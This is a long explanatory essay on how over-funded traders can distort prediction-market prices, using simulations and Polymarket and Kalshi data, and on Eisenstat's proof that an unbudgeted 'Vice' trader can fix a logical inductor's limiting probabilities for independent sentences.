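The bets in both experiments were random, so any lasting effect on the price was distortion. The experiments also show that a trader doesn't have to be rich to move a price if few others are paying attention. Rasooly and Rozzi think they may have understated the problem, since a real manipulator could keep betting, but they also suspect that a very large price change would look implausible and attract more opposing bets.

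### One whale against a hundred bettors

A trader with much more money than everyone else could afford to keep betting against them. Smart, Mark and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, simulated such a "whale" in an election market with 100 ordinary bettors. Each ordinary bettor saw a noisy but unbiased signal of the candidate's true support and updated their valuation over 100 time steps. The whale ignored all evidence and always valued the shares at 0.6, about 0.1 too high.

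The researchers varied the wealthy trader's share of the money in steps of ten percentage points and ran 100 simulations at each step. The trader needed about 40% of all the money to cause a meaningful error in the price, but this figure depends on how wrong the trader was.

Smart and colleagues also derive a formula for the price once it has settled:

price error = whale's share of the money × whale's own error.

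With 40% of the money and an error of 0.1, the whale shifts the price by 0.04. A whale with only 10% of the money would shift it as far if its error were 0.4. The formula has no threshold below which a whale is harmless. Small whales affected the price in the simulation, but the effect was hard to see among the ordinary bettors' random errors.

This is the linear pool again, although these bettors differ in their attitudes to risk and don't all follow the Kelly rule. The formula also treats the whale's share of the money as fixed. In a real market, a whale that keeps overpaying will lose money when the contracts pay out, and its share will shrink. Even before then, the simulated whale gave well-informed bettors a chance to profit by trading against it, and their median return rose.

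Stubborn bettors, who respond slowly to new evidence, made the distortion worse by taking longer to correct the price. Herding bettors move their valuation towards the current price. To study herding, Smart and colleagues gave the whale 30% of the money and varied how much weight the others put on the price. Small and moderate amounts of herding made little difference to how quickly the price recovered. When the others relied entirely on the price, it recovered more slowly and swung back and forth.

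The 40% figure is not a safety limit for real markets, because the simulated bettors steadily received independent information about the truth and only the whale had a fixed bias. If the ordinary bettors had shared a bias or had no information, the price would have been wrong even without a whale, and their money would have done little to correct it.

### Who moves the price on Polymarket and Kalshi

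The distorting trader in these studies knew nothing useful, by design. On real markets, the most influential traders may know more than everyone else. *Why prediction markets work* (Siemroth, 2014) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. Someone who can bet a large sum gains more from being right, so richer traders have more reason to pay for good information. Their larger bets then give that information more weight in the price.

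The best evidence comes from Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency. Gómez-Cram and colleagues, from London Business School and Yale, studied 1.72 million accounts, 210,322 markets and $13.76 billion of trading. Their main result, in *Information Leakage at Population Scale* (2026), is that 3.14% of the accounts were responsible for most of the price discovery, meaning the movement of prices towards the right answer. They identified these accounts with a test that randomises the direction of trades, to separate skill from luck.

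One of the researchers calls this "the wisdom of the informed minority, not the crowd" in City AM's *How are prediction markets like Polymarket more accurate than Wall Street analysts?*. The article also describes a separate study of company earnings, in which prediction markets had the right forecast 78% of the time a day before the announcements, compared with 62% for Wall Street analysts.

The small group that moved prices, mostly in the right direction, was not the same as the richest traders. According to ForkLog's *Researchers Question the 'Wisdom of Crowds' on Polymarket*, only 12% of the most profitable accounts showed real skill. *Whether Is Not When* (2026) cites a finding that the top 1% of profitable users took 76.5% of all profits. If most big winners were lucky rather than skilled, much of the money concentrated through Polymarket belongs to people with no special insight.

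In the Kelly model, wealth becomes a reliable record of accuracy only after many bets. A single huge bet can make a trader rich by luck, and until later bets go wrong, that trader has as much influence per dollar as a skilled one.

On Kalshi, a regulated American exchange, more active traders seem to be more accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) groups Kalshi traders by how often they traded. Those with more than 5,000 trades were 0.2% of users and accounted for 78.7% of the dollar volume. They earned 1.5% on the money they traded, while people who made a single trade lost 55.9%. They also showed no partisan pattern in their trading, and their trades moved prices the most.

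The 1.5% return is a group average, so some of the heaviest traders may have been consistently wrong. But if the group had mainly been distorting prices, we would expect it to have lost money to everyone else, as the simulated whale did. It made money instead, which suggests that the concentration of trading on Kalshi mostly added information to prices.

Some of the information may be off-limits to traders. Gómez-Cram and colleagues flagged 1,950 Polymarket accounts as possible insiders. *Information Leakage at Population Scale* also mentions a case involving an American service member and classified intelligence about Venezuela's Nicolás Maduro. An insider's trades make the price more accurate, but the insider profits at the expense of people who had no access to the information.

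A single large bet is harder to judge. Before the 2024 American presidential election, a French trader bet $45 million on Donald Trump through Polymarket. Smart and colleagues note that this temporarily raised Trump's odds. Trump won, so the bet made the trader richer.

Trump's victory doesn't tell us much about whether the trader had good information. Suppose an informed trader would have given Trump a 90% chance of winning, and someone betting on a hunch would have had a 50% chance of picking the winner. The victory then multiplies the odds that the trader was informed by 1.8. That is only weak evidence, but the trader still received the full payout. The bet probably distorted the price if the trader had no information and probably improved it if they did, and one election can't show which happened.

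### Questions that never pay out

These markets were all due to resolve. If a question never resolves, the rich trader in the Kelly example never loses the $492. If the market eventually cancels the bet and returns the stakes, the trader still has $800 and the same weight as before. The price can stay at 0.74 indefinitely, whether or not the trader's belief of 0.9 was reasonable.

If the market holds the stakes instead, the result can be even worse. The other traders staked a larger fraction of their wealth, so they have $27 left to bet elsewhere, while the rich trader has $308. The rich trader's share of the available money has risen from 80% to 92%, although nobody has been proved right.

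Kelly bettors who knew in advance that a share would never pay wouldn't bet at all. Such a share is worth only what someone else will give for it, and researching the answer earns no profit. Siemroth's reason for expecting rich traders to be well informed therefore no longer applies. The people most likely to remain are those who want the price high or low for some other reason, and they could set it with quite modest sums.

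Unlike the members of a linear pool with fixed weights, traders in a market choose how much to stake on each question. A trader with 5% of all the money could therefore have almost all the weight on a question that everyone else ignores. A badly wrong price attracts opponents who hope to make money, but only if the question has a payout.

One possible remedy is to pay traders according to the market's own final price. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) objects that such a market is a bubble, since its shares have no fundamental value. It also describes a market on whether scientific studies would replicate, which the organisers settled at the final prices because the replications were taking too long. 75% of the market's predictions were correct, but its traders had expected to be paid on the real results, so their accuracy is no evidence that people would bet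 honestly if they knew the final price would determine their pay.

A rich trader could exploit this rule without knowing anything about the question. The basic pricing formula that Manifold uses keeps the product of a market's stocks of "yes" and "no" shares constant. If a market starts with 1,000 of each, the price is 0.50. Someone who spends $1,000 on "yes" gets 1,500 shares and raises the price to 0.80. If the market then closes and pays 80 cents a share, they receive $1,200, a profit of $200. Spending $2,000 would bring a profit of $400. As long as nobody else trades last, the trader makes money by distorting the price, which the payout was supposed to discourage.

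*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) proposes a more careful design. Participants arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast, the market ends with a small fixed probability. The last few participants get a flat fee, and everyone else's pay depends on how much they improved on the forecast before theirs, with the final forecast treated as the truth.

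If q is a participant's forecast, q₀ is the previous one and r is the final one, the payment is

r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀)).

Someone who moves the forecast from 0.5 to 0.7 gains 0.17 if the final forecast is 0.8 and loses 0.17 if it is 0.4. The final participant has seen every earlier forecast as well as their own evidence, so their forecast should be the best available substitute for an answer.

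The danger is that a participant might influence the forecast that determines their pay. Srinivasan and colleagues give an example in which the first participant has evidence for a probability of 0.49, but could have had evidence for 0.99. The second participant knows very little and believes whatever the first one reports. An honest report of 0.49 scores about −0.69, while a false report of 0.99 scores about −0.06, because the second participant repeats it with confidence.

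The solution is to put enough other people between the end of the market and each participant whose pay depends on their report. If these people have independent evidence, it will outweigh a false report, so each participant does best by being honest as long as the others are honest too. The last few participants get a flat fee because too few people come after them. The number of people required grows only slowly as the designer tolerates less incentive to lie.

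The proof assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, reasons perfectly, reports only once, and has evidence that is independent of everyone else's given the true answer. Someone with many accounts could supply both an early false report and the later ones that are supposed to correct it. The paper doesn't test the design on real people, and it notes that experiments with related methods have had mixed results.

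Participants could also coordinate by all repeating the same forecast, but they have little reason to, since nobody would improve on it and the payments would be zero. Or they could all swap the meanings of "yes" and "no". Srinivasan and colleagues consider this less plausible than honest reporting, but the market's payments would not reveal the swap.

The design is meant for questions like whether a policy worked, where people have real evidence but nobody will ever announce the answer. It can't create evidence on questions where there is none. If a market on such a question opens at 0.7 and everyone shares that prior, each honest participant will report 0.7. The market will close at 0.7 and pay only the flat fees, and whoever chose the prior will have dictated the answer.

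## An over-funded trader in a logical inductor

A logical inductor is a market in which computer programs trade shares in mathematical sentences. Shares in independent sentences, such as the continuum hypothesis, never pay out, but the market still prices them. In October 2016, Sam Eisenstat proved that a designer can choose where such a price ends up by giving one trader much more money than the rest.

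### Uncertainty about mathematics

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about the result of a calculation. *Logical Induction* illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, it follows logically from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does. The laws of probability require a claim to be at least as probable as anything that implies it. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain of the digit, even without having worked it out.

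A logical inductor has to obey these laws only in the limit. A slow deductive process proves one theorem after another, and the inductor is meant to give sensible probabilities to sentences the process hasn't reached. For example, if no efficient method can predict the late digits of π, the inductor learns to give a probability of about 10% to the claim that a particular late digit is a 7.

These probabilities are the market's prices, and a share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. Each day the market sets new prices, and the traders buy and sell at them. A trader can also sell shares it doesn't own. It then receives the price now and owes $1 per share if the sentence is true.

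### What counts as beating the market

Traders on a prediction market eventually find out how much they have won, but a bet on an independent sentence never settles, because the sentence is never proved or disproved. Logical induction therefore values a trader's holdings separately in every world that is still possible. A world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence, and each new theorem eliminates the worlds that contradict it.

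Suppose a trader buys one share in a sentence for 60 cents. The trader is up 40 cents in worlds where the sentence is true and down 60 cents in worlds where it is false. If the sentence is independent, both kinds of world remain possible forever, so both valuations remain possible too.

A trader exploits the market if, across all the worlds that are still possible, its losses are bounded but its gains are not. The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient trader exploits the market. A trader is efficient if its program's running time is at most polynomial in the day number. Any computable sequence of prices that meets this criterion is a logical inductor.

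This definition lets traders profit on questions that never pay out, because a hypothetical profit counts as long as no theorem rules out the world it occurs in. If the price of an independent sentence kept swinging between 0.4 and 0.6, for instance, a trader could repeatedly buy at 0.4 and sell at 0.6, making 20 cents in every world each time. It could do this forever, so a logical inductor's prices have to settle down.

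The criterion requires prices to settle but only loosely restricts where. It keeps the limiting probability of an independent sentence away from 0 and 1, but a price that settles at 0.3 or 0.7 doesn't offer traders the easy profit that a swinging price does.

### How the algorithm sets its prices

*Existence Proof of Logical Inductor* (Fletcher, 2017) describes the three parts of the standard algorithm for a logical inductor. The market maker finds prices that a given trader can't profit from. The budgeter limits a trader's losses. The trading firm combines all the efficient traders into one large trader, and the market maker then sets prices against that trader.

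The market maker sees in advance how many shares the large trader would buy or sell at every possible price. Its rule for adjusting a trial price is

adjusted price = trial price + number of shares the trader would buy,

with the result kept between 0 and 1. If the trader would sell, the number is negative and the price falls. The market maker looks for a price that this rule leaves unchanged.

Suppose that, at a price of m, one program wants to buy 0.8 − m shares of a sentence and another wants to buy 0.4 − m, with negative numbers meaning sales. At 0.5 they want to buy a net 0.2 shares, so the rule raises the price to 0.7. At 0.7 they want to sell a net 0.2, so the rule returns the price to 0.5. Applying the rule repeatedly would keep the price alternating between 0.5 and 0.7. At 0.6, however, one program buys 0.2 shares and the other sells 0.2, so the price doesn't change.

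Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such a price exists for all sentences at once if orders change continuously with prices. Without continuity, such a price may not exist. For example, if a program bought one share at any price below 0.5 and sold one at 0.5 or above, no price would balance its orders. Logical induction therefore allows only traders whose orders vary continuously with prices.

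At a fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, the large trader's purchases and sales of the sentence cancel out. At a price of 1, it may still be buying, but it pays $1 for something worth at most $1. At a price of 0, it may still be selling, but it receives nothing. So the trader can't profit in any world. The algorithm finds the fixed point only approximately, with an error small enough that the trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n. Its total gain over all days is therefore at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1.

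The budgeter takes a trader and a loss limit b. Before each day's trading, it checks how far down the trader is in every world that is still possible. If the day's orders could take the trader past the limit, the budgeter scales them down. For example, suppose a trader with a limit of $1 is already down 80 cents in some world, and its new orders could lose another 50 cents there. The budgeter cuts each order to 40% of its size. A trader that would never have reached its limit trades as before.

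The trading firm needs these limits because it combines all efficient traders from a numbered list, and most of them are useless. Trader l starts on day l. The firm includes infinitely many copies of each trader, with loss limits of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and weights the orders of trader l's copy with limit $b by 2^(−l−b).

| Trader | Loss limit | Weight | Most the firm can lose on this copy |
|---|---|---|---|
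| 1 | $1 | 1/4 | $0.25 |
| 1 | $2 | 1/8 | $0.25 |
| 1 | $3 | 1/16 | $0.19 |
| 2 | $1 | 1/8 | $0.13 |
| 2 | $2 | 1/16 | $0.13 |
| 10 | $1 | 1/2,048 | $0.0005 |

Across all its limits, trader 1 can lose the firm at most $1, trader 2 at most 50 cents, trader 3 at most 25 cents, and so on. The infinite list of traders can therefore lose the firm at most $2 in any world that is still possible.

This is enough to show that no efficient trader exploits the market. Suppose trader 3 never falls more than $4.50 below where it started. Its copy with a $5 limit then trades without interference and has a weight of 1/256. The firm as a whole can't gain more than $1, and its other traders can't lose more than $2, so trader 3's weighted gain is at most $3. Its own gain is therefore at most 256 × $3 = $768. This bound is loose but finite, and the same argument works for every trader on the list.

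The algorithm shows that a logical inductor exists. *Logical Induction* presents the algorithm as theoretically interesting but impractical, since it wastes computing resources and may take an extremely long time to reach good probabilities.

The order of the list is also arbitrary. Trader 1 has 512 times the weight of trader 10 because of its position, not its record. Reordering the list still gives a logical inductor, but it may change the limiting probabilities of independent sentences. Those probabilities are very hard to determine with the standard algorithm.

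### Universal inductors and what "dense" means

Eisenstat's theorem is about the universal inductor, a variant of the logical inductor that Scott Garrabrant had defined shortly before. A universal inductor assigns probabilities to infinite strings of bits. Each bit gives the truth value of one sentence, 1 for true and 0 for false, so a whole string describes a world.

A universal inductor receives no theorems, so every string of bits always remains possible. To reason about a particular theory, such as the standard axioms of arithmetic, we match its sentences to bits and condition on its theorems as they are proved. The resulting probabilities form a logical inductor for that theory. The inductor is called universal because this works for any consistent theory.

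The prices of a universal inductor also form a probability distribution every day, whereas an ordinary logical inductor's prices may do so only in the limit. The universal inductor's market maker therefore searches among distributions. On a given day the traders have mentioned only finitely many bits, so it looks for a suitable distribution over strings long enough to include those bits and treats later bits as fair coin flips. If orders would push the prices outside the set of distributions, the adjustment rule moves them to the nearest distribution.

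The prices converge over time to a distribution over infinite strings. By the theorem, the limits of universal inductors are dense in the weak topology. This means that for any distribution and any finite list of continuous functions, some universal inductor has a limit that matches the distribution's expected values for those functions as closely as you like.

A quantity is continuous here if the early bits of a string determine it to any accuracy you want. For example, we can read a string as a binary fraction between 0 and 1, and the first ten bits fix this number to within 1/1,024. Matching the probabilities of the 1,024 possible ten-bit beginnings is therefore enough to match the chosen distribution's average for this number to the same accuracy.

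The theorem doesn't make every distribution a limit, because each universal inductor is a computable sequence and there are far more distributions than computer programs. The limits are dense just as the rational numbers are, with some fraction as close as you like to √2 although none equals it. Under stricter measures of closeness, which compare distributions on all events at once, the limits are no longer dense.

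The proof appears in the post *Logical inductor limits are dense under pointwise convergence*. The list of recent posts alongside *Open thread, Oct. 17* (2016), on the discussion site LessWrong, attributes it to Eisenstat and dates it to 6 October 2016. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2016), where Garrabrant and colleagues developed logical induction, announced the post in its November newsletter.

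A linear pool of two logical inductors seems to be an easier way to choose a limit, but it isn't always a logical inductor itself. If one inductor's price for a sentence approaches 0.6 and another's approaches 0.8, their average approaches 0.7. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* answers a question of Eisenstat's by constructing two inductors whose average is not a logical inductor. The second has to withstand slower and more powerful traders, which can compute the truth of a certain series of sentences, so its prices for those sentences have to approach 0 or 1.

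To see how averaging can fail, suppose the first inductor gives each of those sentences a probability of 0.5. The average is then about 0.75 for the true ones and 0.25 for the false ones. A fast trader can't compute which sentences are true on its own, but it can tell from the average price. It can buy every sentence priced above 0.5 and make about 25 cents a share, any number of times.

### The trader called Vice

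Eisenstat's method leaves the trading firm unchanged and adds one more trader, called Vice in the proof. The designer first divides the possible strings into a finite number of groups, such as the 1,024 sets of strings with the same first ten bits, and picks a target probability for each. The targets must be positive rational numbers that sum to 1. If the chosen distribution gives a group zero probability, the designer instead uses a positive target small enough to make as little difference as desired.

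Suitable groups always exist. For any string, a long enough beginning determines every quantity on the list to within the required accuracy. By a property of these strings called compactness, a finite number of such beginnings is enough to cover every string. Removing any overlaps leaves the designer with a finite set of groups within which the quantities barely vary.

For each group, one sentence states that the true string belongs to it. If the target for this sentence is p and today's price is m, Vice buys p − m shares when the price is below the target and sells m − p shares when it is above.

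Vice is a simple enough program that the trading firm's list already includes it, along with similar traders for every other possible set of rational targets. The firm gives these traders small weights and uses budgeters to limit their losses. The extra copy of Vice joins the market with a weight of 1 and no budgeter. The market maker then sets prices against the combined trades of the firm and this extra copy.

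Vice's weight of 1 equals the combined weight of all the copies in the trading firm. In a linear pool, a component with half the total weight would influence the answer but not dictate it. Vice's advantage comes from being able to keep trading after losses that would stop the others.

### Why the price has to reach the target

It isn't obvious that the result is still a logical inductor. Vice follows a fixed rule with no limit on its budget, so it seems easy to exploit, and if some efficient trader could take unlimited money from it, the market would fail the criterion. The proof has to show that Vice's losses are limited even though the algorithm imposes no limit on them.

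The market maker ensures that Vice and the trading firm together never gain more than $1 in any world. The firm never loses more than $2. Vice's gains are the combined gains minus the firm's, so Vice can never gain more than $1 + $2 = $3, whichever string is the true one.

Next, value Vice's holdings at the target probabilities. A share that cost m is worth p by this measure, which is a profit of p − m. Vice bought p − m of them, so the day's profit is

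(p − m) × (p − m) = (p − m)².

When the price m is above the target p, Vice sells m − p shares at a profit of m − p each, so it gains (m − p)², just as it does when the price is below the target. The value of Vice's holdings at the target probabilities starts at zero and never falls, because a square can't be negative.

That value is an average over the groups, weighted by their targets. If Vice were far down in one group, it would have to be up in others to keep the average from going below zero. But it can't be more than $3 up in any of them. In a group with target p, the average stays at zero or above only if

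Vice's loss ≤ 3 × (1 − p)/p.

This is why every target has to be positive. A group with a target of zero wouldn't count in the average, so Vice's loss there could be arbitrarily large.

Because Vice's losses are limited, the earlier argument about efficient traders works again with larger numbers. If Vice can lose at most $7, the trading firm can gain at most $1 + $7 = $8. The other traders in the firm may lose $2, so any one copy's weighted gain is at most $10. Trader 3 in the earlier example could now make up to $2,560 instead of $768, but its gains are still bounded, so the market remains an inductor.

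The price therefore also converges to the target. Vice's holdings are worth at most $3 in every world, so they are worth at most $3 at the target probabilities. That value grows each day by at least (p − m)², the square of the gap between price and target. The squared gaps therefore add up to at most 3, even over infinitely many days, so the gaps must shrink to zero.

The market's limiting distribution therefore gives the chosen groups exactly their target probabilities. The quantities on the list hardly vary within a group, so their averages are as close to the desired averages as the designer wanted, which completes the proof. Eisenstat notes that, as far as he knows, this was the first logical inductor with a known limiting probability for a particular independent sentence.

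### One sentence, with a target of 0.7

The proof also applies to ordinary logical inductors with few changes. Suppose a Vice trades only in an independent sentence φ, with a target of 0.7, and the other traders keep the price at 0.6.

Vice buys 0.1 shares a day and pays 6 cents for them. If φ is true, they are worth 10 cents, so Vice gains $0.04. If φ is false, it loses $0.06. At the target odds, the average is

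0.7 × 0.04 − 0.3 × 0.06 = $0.01,

which is 0.1², as the formula requires. In the version for universal inductors, Vice also trades in "not φ", with a target of 0.3 against a price of 0.4. Those trades mirror the ones in φ and double all three figures.

| Days at 0.6 | Vice's position if φ is true | If φ is false | At the target odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$0.04 | −$0.06 | +$0.01 |
| 25 | +$1.00 | −$1.50 | +$0.25 |
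| 50 | +$2.00 | −$3.00 | +$0.50 |
| 75 | +$3.00 | −$4.50 | +$0.75 |

If the price stayed at 0.6, then on day 76 Vice would be more than $3 up in the worlds where φ is true. The market maker and the budgeters rule out a gain that large, so the price can't stay at 0.6 that long.

Other traders have to sell Vice about 0.1 shares every day to keep the price at 0.6. If φ is true, they lose $0.04 a day, and their combined losses reach the $2 limit after 50 days. The market maker's small errors can add up to another dollar, which accounts for the remaining 25 days. The budgeters then allow no more losses, so nobody is left to sell at 0.6 and the price has to rise.

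By day 50 the same traders are $3 up in the worlds where φ is false, but the budgeter checks every possible world separately, so this gain doesn't offset their losses in the worlds where φ is true. A proof of "not φ" would eliminate those worlds and leave the traders $3 richer, but no such proof exists if φ is independent.

Vice is in the same position, with large losses in some worlds that no theorem will ever eliminate, but it can afford them. An unsettled price therefore depends on which trader can sustain its losses longest, and the designer decided that in advance by giving Vice more money.

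Fluctuation doesn't protect the price from Vice either. Suppose the price alternates between 0.6 and 0.8, so that it is right on average. Vice buys 0.1 shares at 0.6 one day and sells them at 0.8 the next, earning $0.02 whether φ is true or false. After 150 rounds, Vice has made $3 in every world, and the alternation has to stop.

More generally, the price can be at least 0.1 away from the target on no more than 300 days, and at least 0.01 away on no more than 30,000. Like the loss guarantee for Bayesian mixtures, the bound limits how much error there can be but not when it happens, so the other traders may still pull the price away from 0.7 on any given day, however late.

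In the limit, though, Vice sets the price of φ. The trading firm contains every efficient trader, including those that keep selling φ at any price above 0.1. Rearranging the list changes their weights, but the price still approaches 0.7. Another designer with the same information about φ, but who preferred 0.2, could change one number in Vice's program and get an inductor that meets the same criterion and has all the good properties that follow from it.

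### How much money is enough

Vice doesn't need unlimited funds. With a target of 0.7, its largest possible loss is 3 × 0.7/0.3 = $7, so a budgeter with a limit of $8 would never interfere, and the proof would work unchanged. The designer could also divide all of Vice's orders by 100. As long as Vice could lose $8 in total, the price would reach the same limit, although the price might be off by at least 0.1 for up to 30,000 days instead of 300.

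So the size of the daily orders affects only the speed. Whether Vice controls the limit depends on how much it can lose before it has to stop, compared with the $2 that all the other traders can lose.

A second over-funded trader would change the outcome. Suppose two copies of Vice have no loss limits, one with a target of 0.7 and the other with a target of 0.3. At price m, their combined order is

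(0.7 − m) + (0.3 − m) = 2 × (0.5 − m).

A single Vice with a target of 0.5 and twice the weight would place this same order, so the price approaches 0.5. If φ is true, the trader with the lower target loses 10 cents a day forever, which its funding allows. Neither trader dictates the limit alone. Together they act as a linear pool with equal weights and still prevent all other traders from influencing the limit.

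The money that a single Vice needs also depends on how extreme its target is.

| Target for φ | Most that Vice can lose |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | $3 |
| 0.7 | $7 |
| 0.9 | $27 |
| 0.99 | $297 |
| 0.999 | $2,997 |

These are upper bounds from the proof, and the actual losses might be smaller. A finite amount is enough for any target short of certainty, but the bound grows without limit as the target approaches 1, and the argument fails at 1.

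## What the over-funded trader cannot do

Vice, the over-funded trader, can hold the price of an independent sentence at 0.7 because no theorem rules out the worlds in which its bets pay off. If a proof of a sentence turns up, Vice loses control of that sentence's price.

### Sentences with a proof

Suppose Vice has a target of 0.7 for a sentence φ and a loss limit of $8, and the deductive process then proves φ. Other traders bid the price up to 0.9, where Vice sells 0.2 shares a day. It receives 18 cents for shares worth 20 cents, so it loses 2 cents a day in every world still possible. After 400 days it has lost all $8, and the price can rise to 1.

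Without a proof, Vice could have lost at most $1.29 in the worlds where φ is true. That limit relied on the worlds where φ is false, in which Vice could never be more than $3 up. A proof eliminates those worlds, so the budgeters stop checking them. Vice's imaginary gains there can then grow without limit, and so can its real losses.

In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every logical inductor's price for a provable sentence approaches 1. If the price settled at 0.95, a trader could wait for the proof and then buy a share every day, making 5 cents each time at no risk. A trader could similarly sell shares in a sentence that the axioms refute, so its price approaches 0.

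A trader with limited funds can't impose its target on a long series of settled questions either. Suppose 10% of the late digits of π are 7s, and a version of Vice tries to keep the price of "this digit is a 7" at 0.3 for each one. If the other traders hold the price at 0.2, this trader buys 0.1 shares per digit and loses an average of 1 cent per digit, so its $8 lasts for about 800 digits.

### Certainty, and how much it costs to get close

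Vice can't make an independent sentence certain, however much money it has. *Logical Induction* proves this with a trader that starts with $1 and buys one share each time the price halves. It pays at most 50 cents for the first share, 25 cents for the next, and so on.

| Price has fallen below | Shares bought | Most the trader has spent | Least it has gained if φ is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1 | $0.50 | $0.50 |
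| 1/4 | 2 | $0.75 | $1.25 |
| 1/8 | 3 | $0.88 | $2.13 |
| 1/1,024 | 10 | $1.00 | $9.00 |

This trader never spends more than $1. If the price approached 0, the trader would end up with an unlimited number of shares, and because φ is independent, they would always be worth $1 each in some possible world. The trader would exploit the market, so a logical inductor's price for φ can't approach 0. A similar trader that sells shares keeps the price from approaching 1. This result is called non-dogmatism.

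Non-dogmatism applies only to the limit. If we set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, it would still be a logical inductor, because a finite number of bad days can't give any trader unlimited profits.

Vice can still choose a target very close to 0 or 1, but the upper bound on its losses grows without limit as the target approaches either extreme. The halving trader shows that the actual losses must grow too. The lower the price goes, the more money this trader stands to make if φ is true. The market maker's errors and the other traders' losses can cover only $3 of its gains, so Vice has to cover the rest. The trading firm gives the halving trader a small weight, which slows the growth of Vice's losses but doesn't stop it.

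How close to 0 or 1 a price can get also depends on how complex the sentence is. Let κ(φ) be the length in bits of the shortest input that makes a fixed universal computer print φ. For every logical inductor there is a positive constant C such that, if φ is independent,

C × 2^(−κ(φ)) ≤ limiting probability of φ ≤ 1 − C × 2^(−κ(φ)).

These are the Occam bounds, named after Occam's razor because they protect simple sentences more than complex ones. The proof uses a series of traders. Trader k buys up to k + 1 shares of each sentence, but only at prices below 2^(−κ) / (k + 1), so it spends at most 2^(−κ) on that sentence and at most $1 in total. If no constant C worked, every trader would find some unrefuted sentence cheap enough to buy all k + 1 shares, which would be worth $(k + 1) if the sentence were true. The possible profits would then have no limit, although no trader risks more than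 $1.

The Occam bounds allow any target strictly between 0 and 1, because C can differ from one inductor to another. Suppose φ has a complexity of 20 bits, and a designer gives Vice a target of one in a billion. The result is still a logical inductor, but its C can't be more than about 0.001. The same C applies to every other sentence, so the low target weakens the guarantee for all of them. No trader can push an infinite sequence of independent sentences towards 0 faster than their complexity allows.

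### Finitely many questions at a time

Each version of Vice has only a finite list of targets, though it also restricts the prices of sentences logically connected to those targets. For example, if φ implies ψ and φ has a limiting probability of 0.7, the limiting probability of ψ must be at least 0.7. The other traders determine where it ends up between 0.7 and 1.

Some infinite sets of targets are impossible. Suppose a designer wants a universal inductor to treat all the bits as fair coin flips. Vice can arrange this exactly for the first ten bits, or the first million. But if it worked for every bit, the probability that the first n bits are all 1 would be 2⁻ⁿ, which approaches zero as n grows. *Logical Induction* rules this out by proving that if a program can list a set of sentences, and they are consistent with the axioms and each other, then their limiting probabilities all stay above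 some fixed positive number. The same theorem ensures that an inductor gives some positive probability to all the axioms of set theory being true together, although there are infinitely many of them.

Eisenstat's density theorem compares distributions only by a finite list of continuous quantities. A second theorem in the same post shows that, under either of two stricter comparisons, some distributions have no universal inductor's limit close to them. The first is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. The second is strong convergence, which requires the probability of every event to converge, including events that no finite number of bits can confirm.

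The proof uses a string that is too complex to compute even in the limit. A program computes a string in the limit if it revises its guess for each bit only finitely many times and ends with the right one. For example, a program can compute in the limit which other programs eventually stop. It starts with the guess "never stops" for each one and changes that guess if the other program stops. There are more infinite strings than programs, so some strings cannot be computed even this way.

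Let W be one of those strings, and consider the distribution that gives W a probability of 1. Suppose some universal inductor's limit gave W a probability of 0.03. The probabilities of longer and longer beginnings of W would fall towards 0.03, so some beginning would have a probability of 0.05 or less. W would then account for at least 60% of the probability of all strings with that beginning.

This would make it possible to compute W in the limit. For each later bit, a program could check whether the strings with that beginning that have a 1 in that position have more total probability than those that have a 0. The answer would always match W, because W alone has at least 60% of the probability of all strings with that beginning. The program could estimate these shares from the inductor's daily prices and revise its guesses as the prices changed. Since the prices converge, each guess would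 eventually become correct and stay correct. But no program can compute W in the limit, so the inductor must give W a probability of exactly zero.

The total variation distance between the two distributions is therefore 1, the largest possible. A designer could still choose targets that make the first thousand bits of W 99.9% probable, but no universal inductor can give the whole string a nonzero probability.

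Averaging doesn't give a designer every distribution either. *The set of Logical Inductors is not Convex* shows that the average of two logical inductors may not be a logical inductor. Its counterexample uses sentences that refer to their own prices, such as "the first inductor's price for this sentence today is below 0.5". According to a comment on the post, most weighted averages of two different limiting distributions can't be the limit of any logical inductor. There are uncountably many ways to weight the two, but only countably many inductors, because each is a computer program. The comment leaves open whether averages with rational or computable weights are always limits of logical inductors.

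### Unlimited money for a false theorem

In *What happens with logical induction when*, Donald Hobson (2023) asked what would happen if a program with infinite money were convinced that Fermat's last theorem is false. Hobson wondered whether the market would still get basic arithmetic right, and whether it could help us reason about what would be true if a theorem were false.

One reply was that the algorithm would stop working. It finds prices with a fixed-point theorem that needs compactness, which here means roughly that the relevant quantities stay within fixed bounds. Unlimited money removes those bounds. For example, the market maker's rule for adjusting prices gives no usable answer if a trader wants to buy infinitely many shares. The reply left open whether the problem can be avoided.

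Mark Xu, who also answered Hobson, guessed that programs with infinite money could more or less replace the theorem prover if their beliefs were consistent. If their beliefs were inconsistent, there might be no price at which trading stops, or the infinite purchases and sales might cancel at every price between 0 and 1, so the price could be anything in that range.

Eisenstat's Vice avoids this problem. Its total losses are unlimited, but it never trades more than one share of a sentence in a day, and its orders vary continuously with the price, so the market maker can always find a suitable price.

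But if Vice bet against Fermat's last theorem, it could not hold the price down for long. Once the deductive process had proved the theorem, buying shares in it would carry no risk, so the budgeters would let another trader double its order every day. Vice's sales of less than one share a day would soon make no difference, and the price would approach 1. A program with fast-growing orders might hold the price down for longer. If it succeeded forever, though, anyone could make unlimited profits by buying the theorem, and the market would no longer be a logical inductor.

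Reasoning about false theorems, as Hobson hopes to do, is also an open problem in *Logical Induction*. In 1993, a mathematician could have sensibly described what would follow if Fermat's last theorem were false. Since the proof in 1994, its falsity is known to imply every statement, because a contradiction does. An inductor that hasn't yet received the proof needs beliefs about what would follow if the theorem were false. Those beliefs may well be reasonable, but no theorem guarantees it.

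### Is the criterion too weak?

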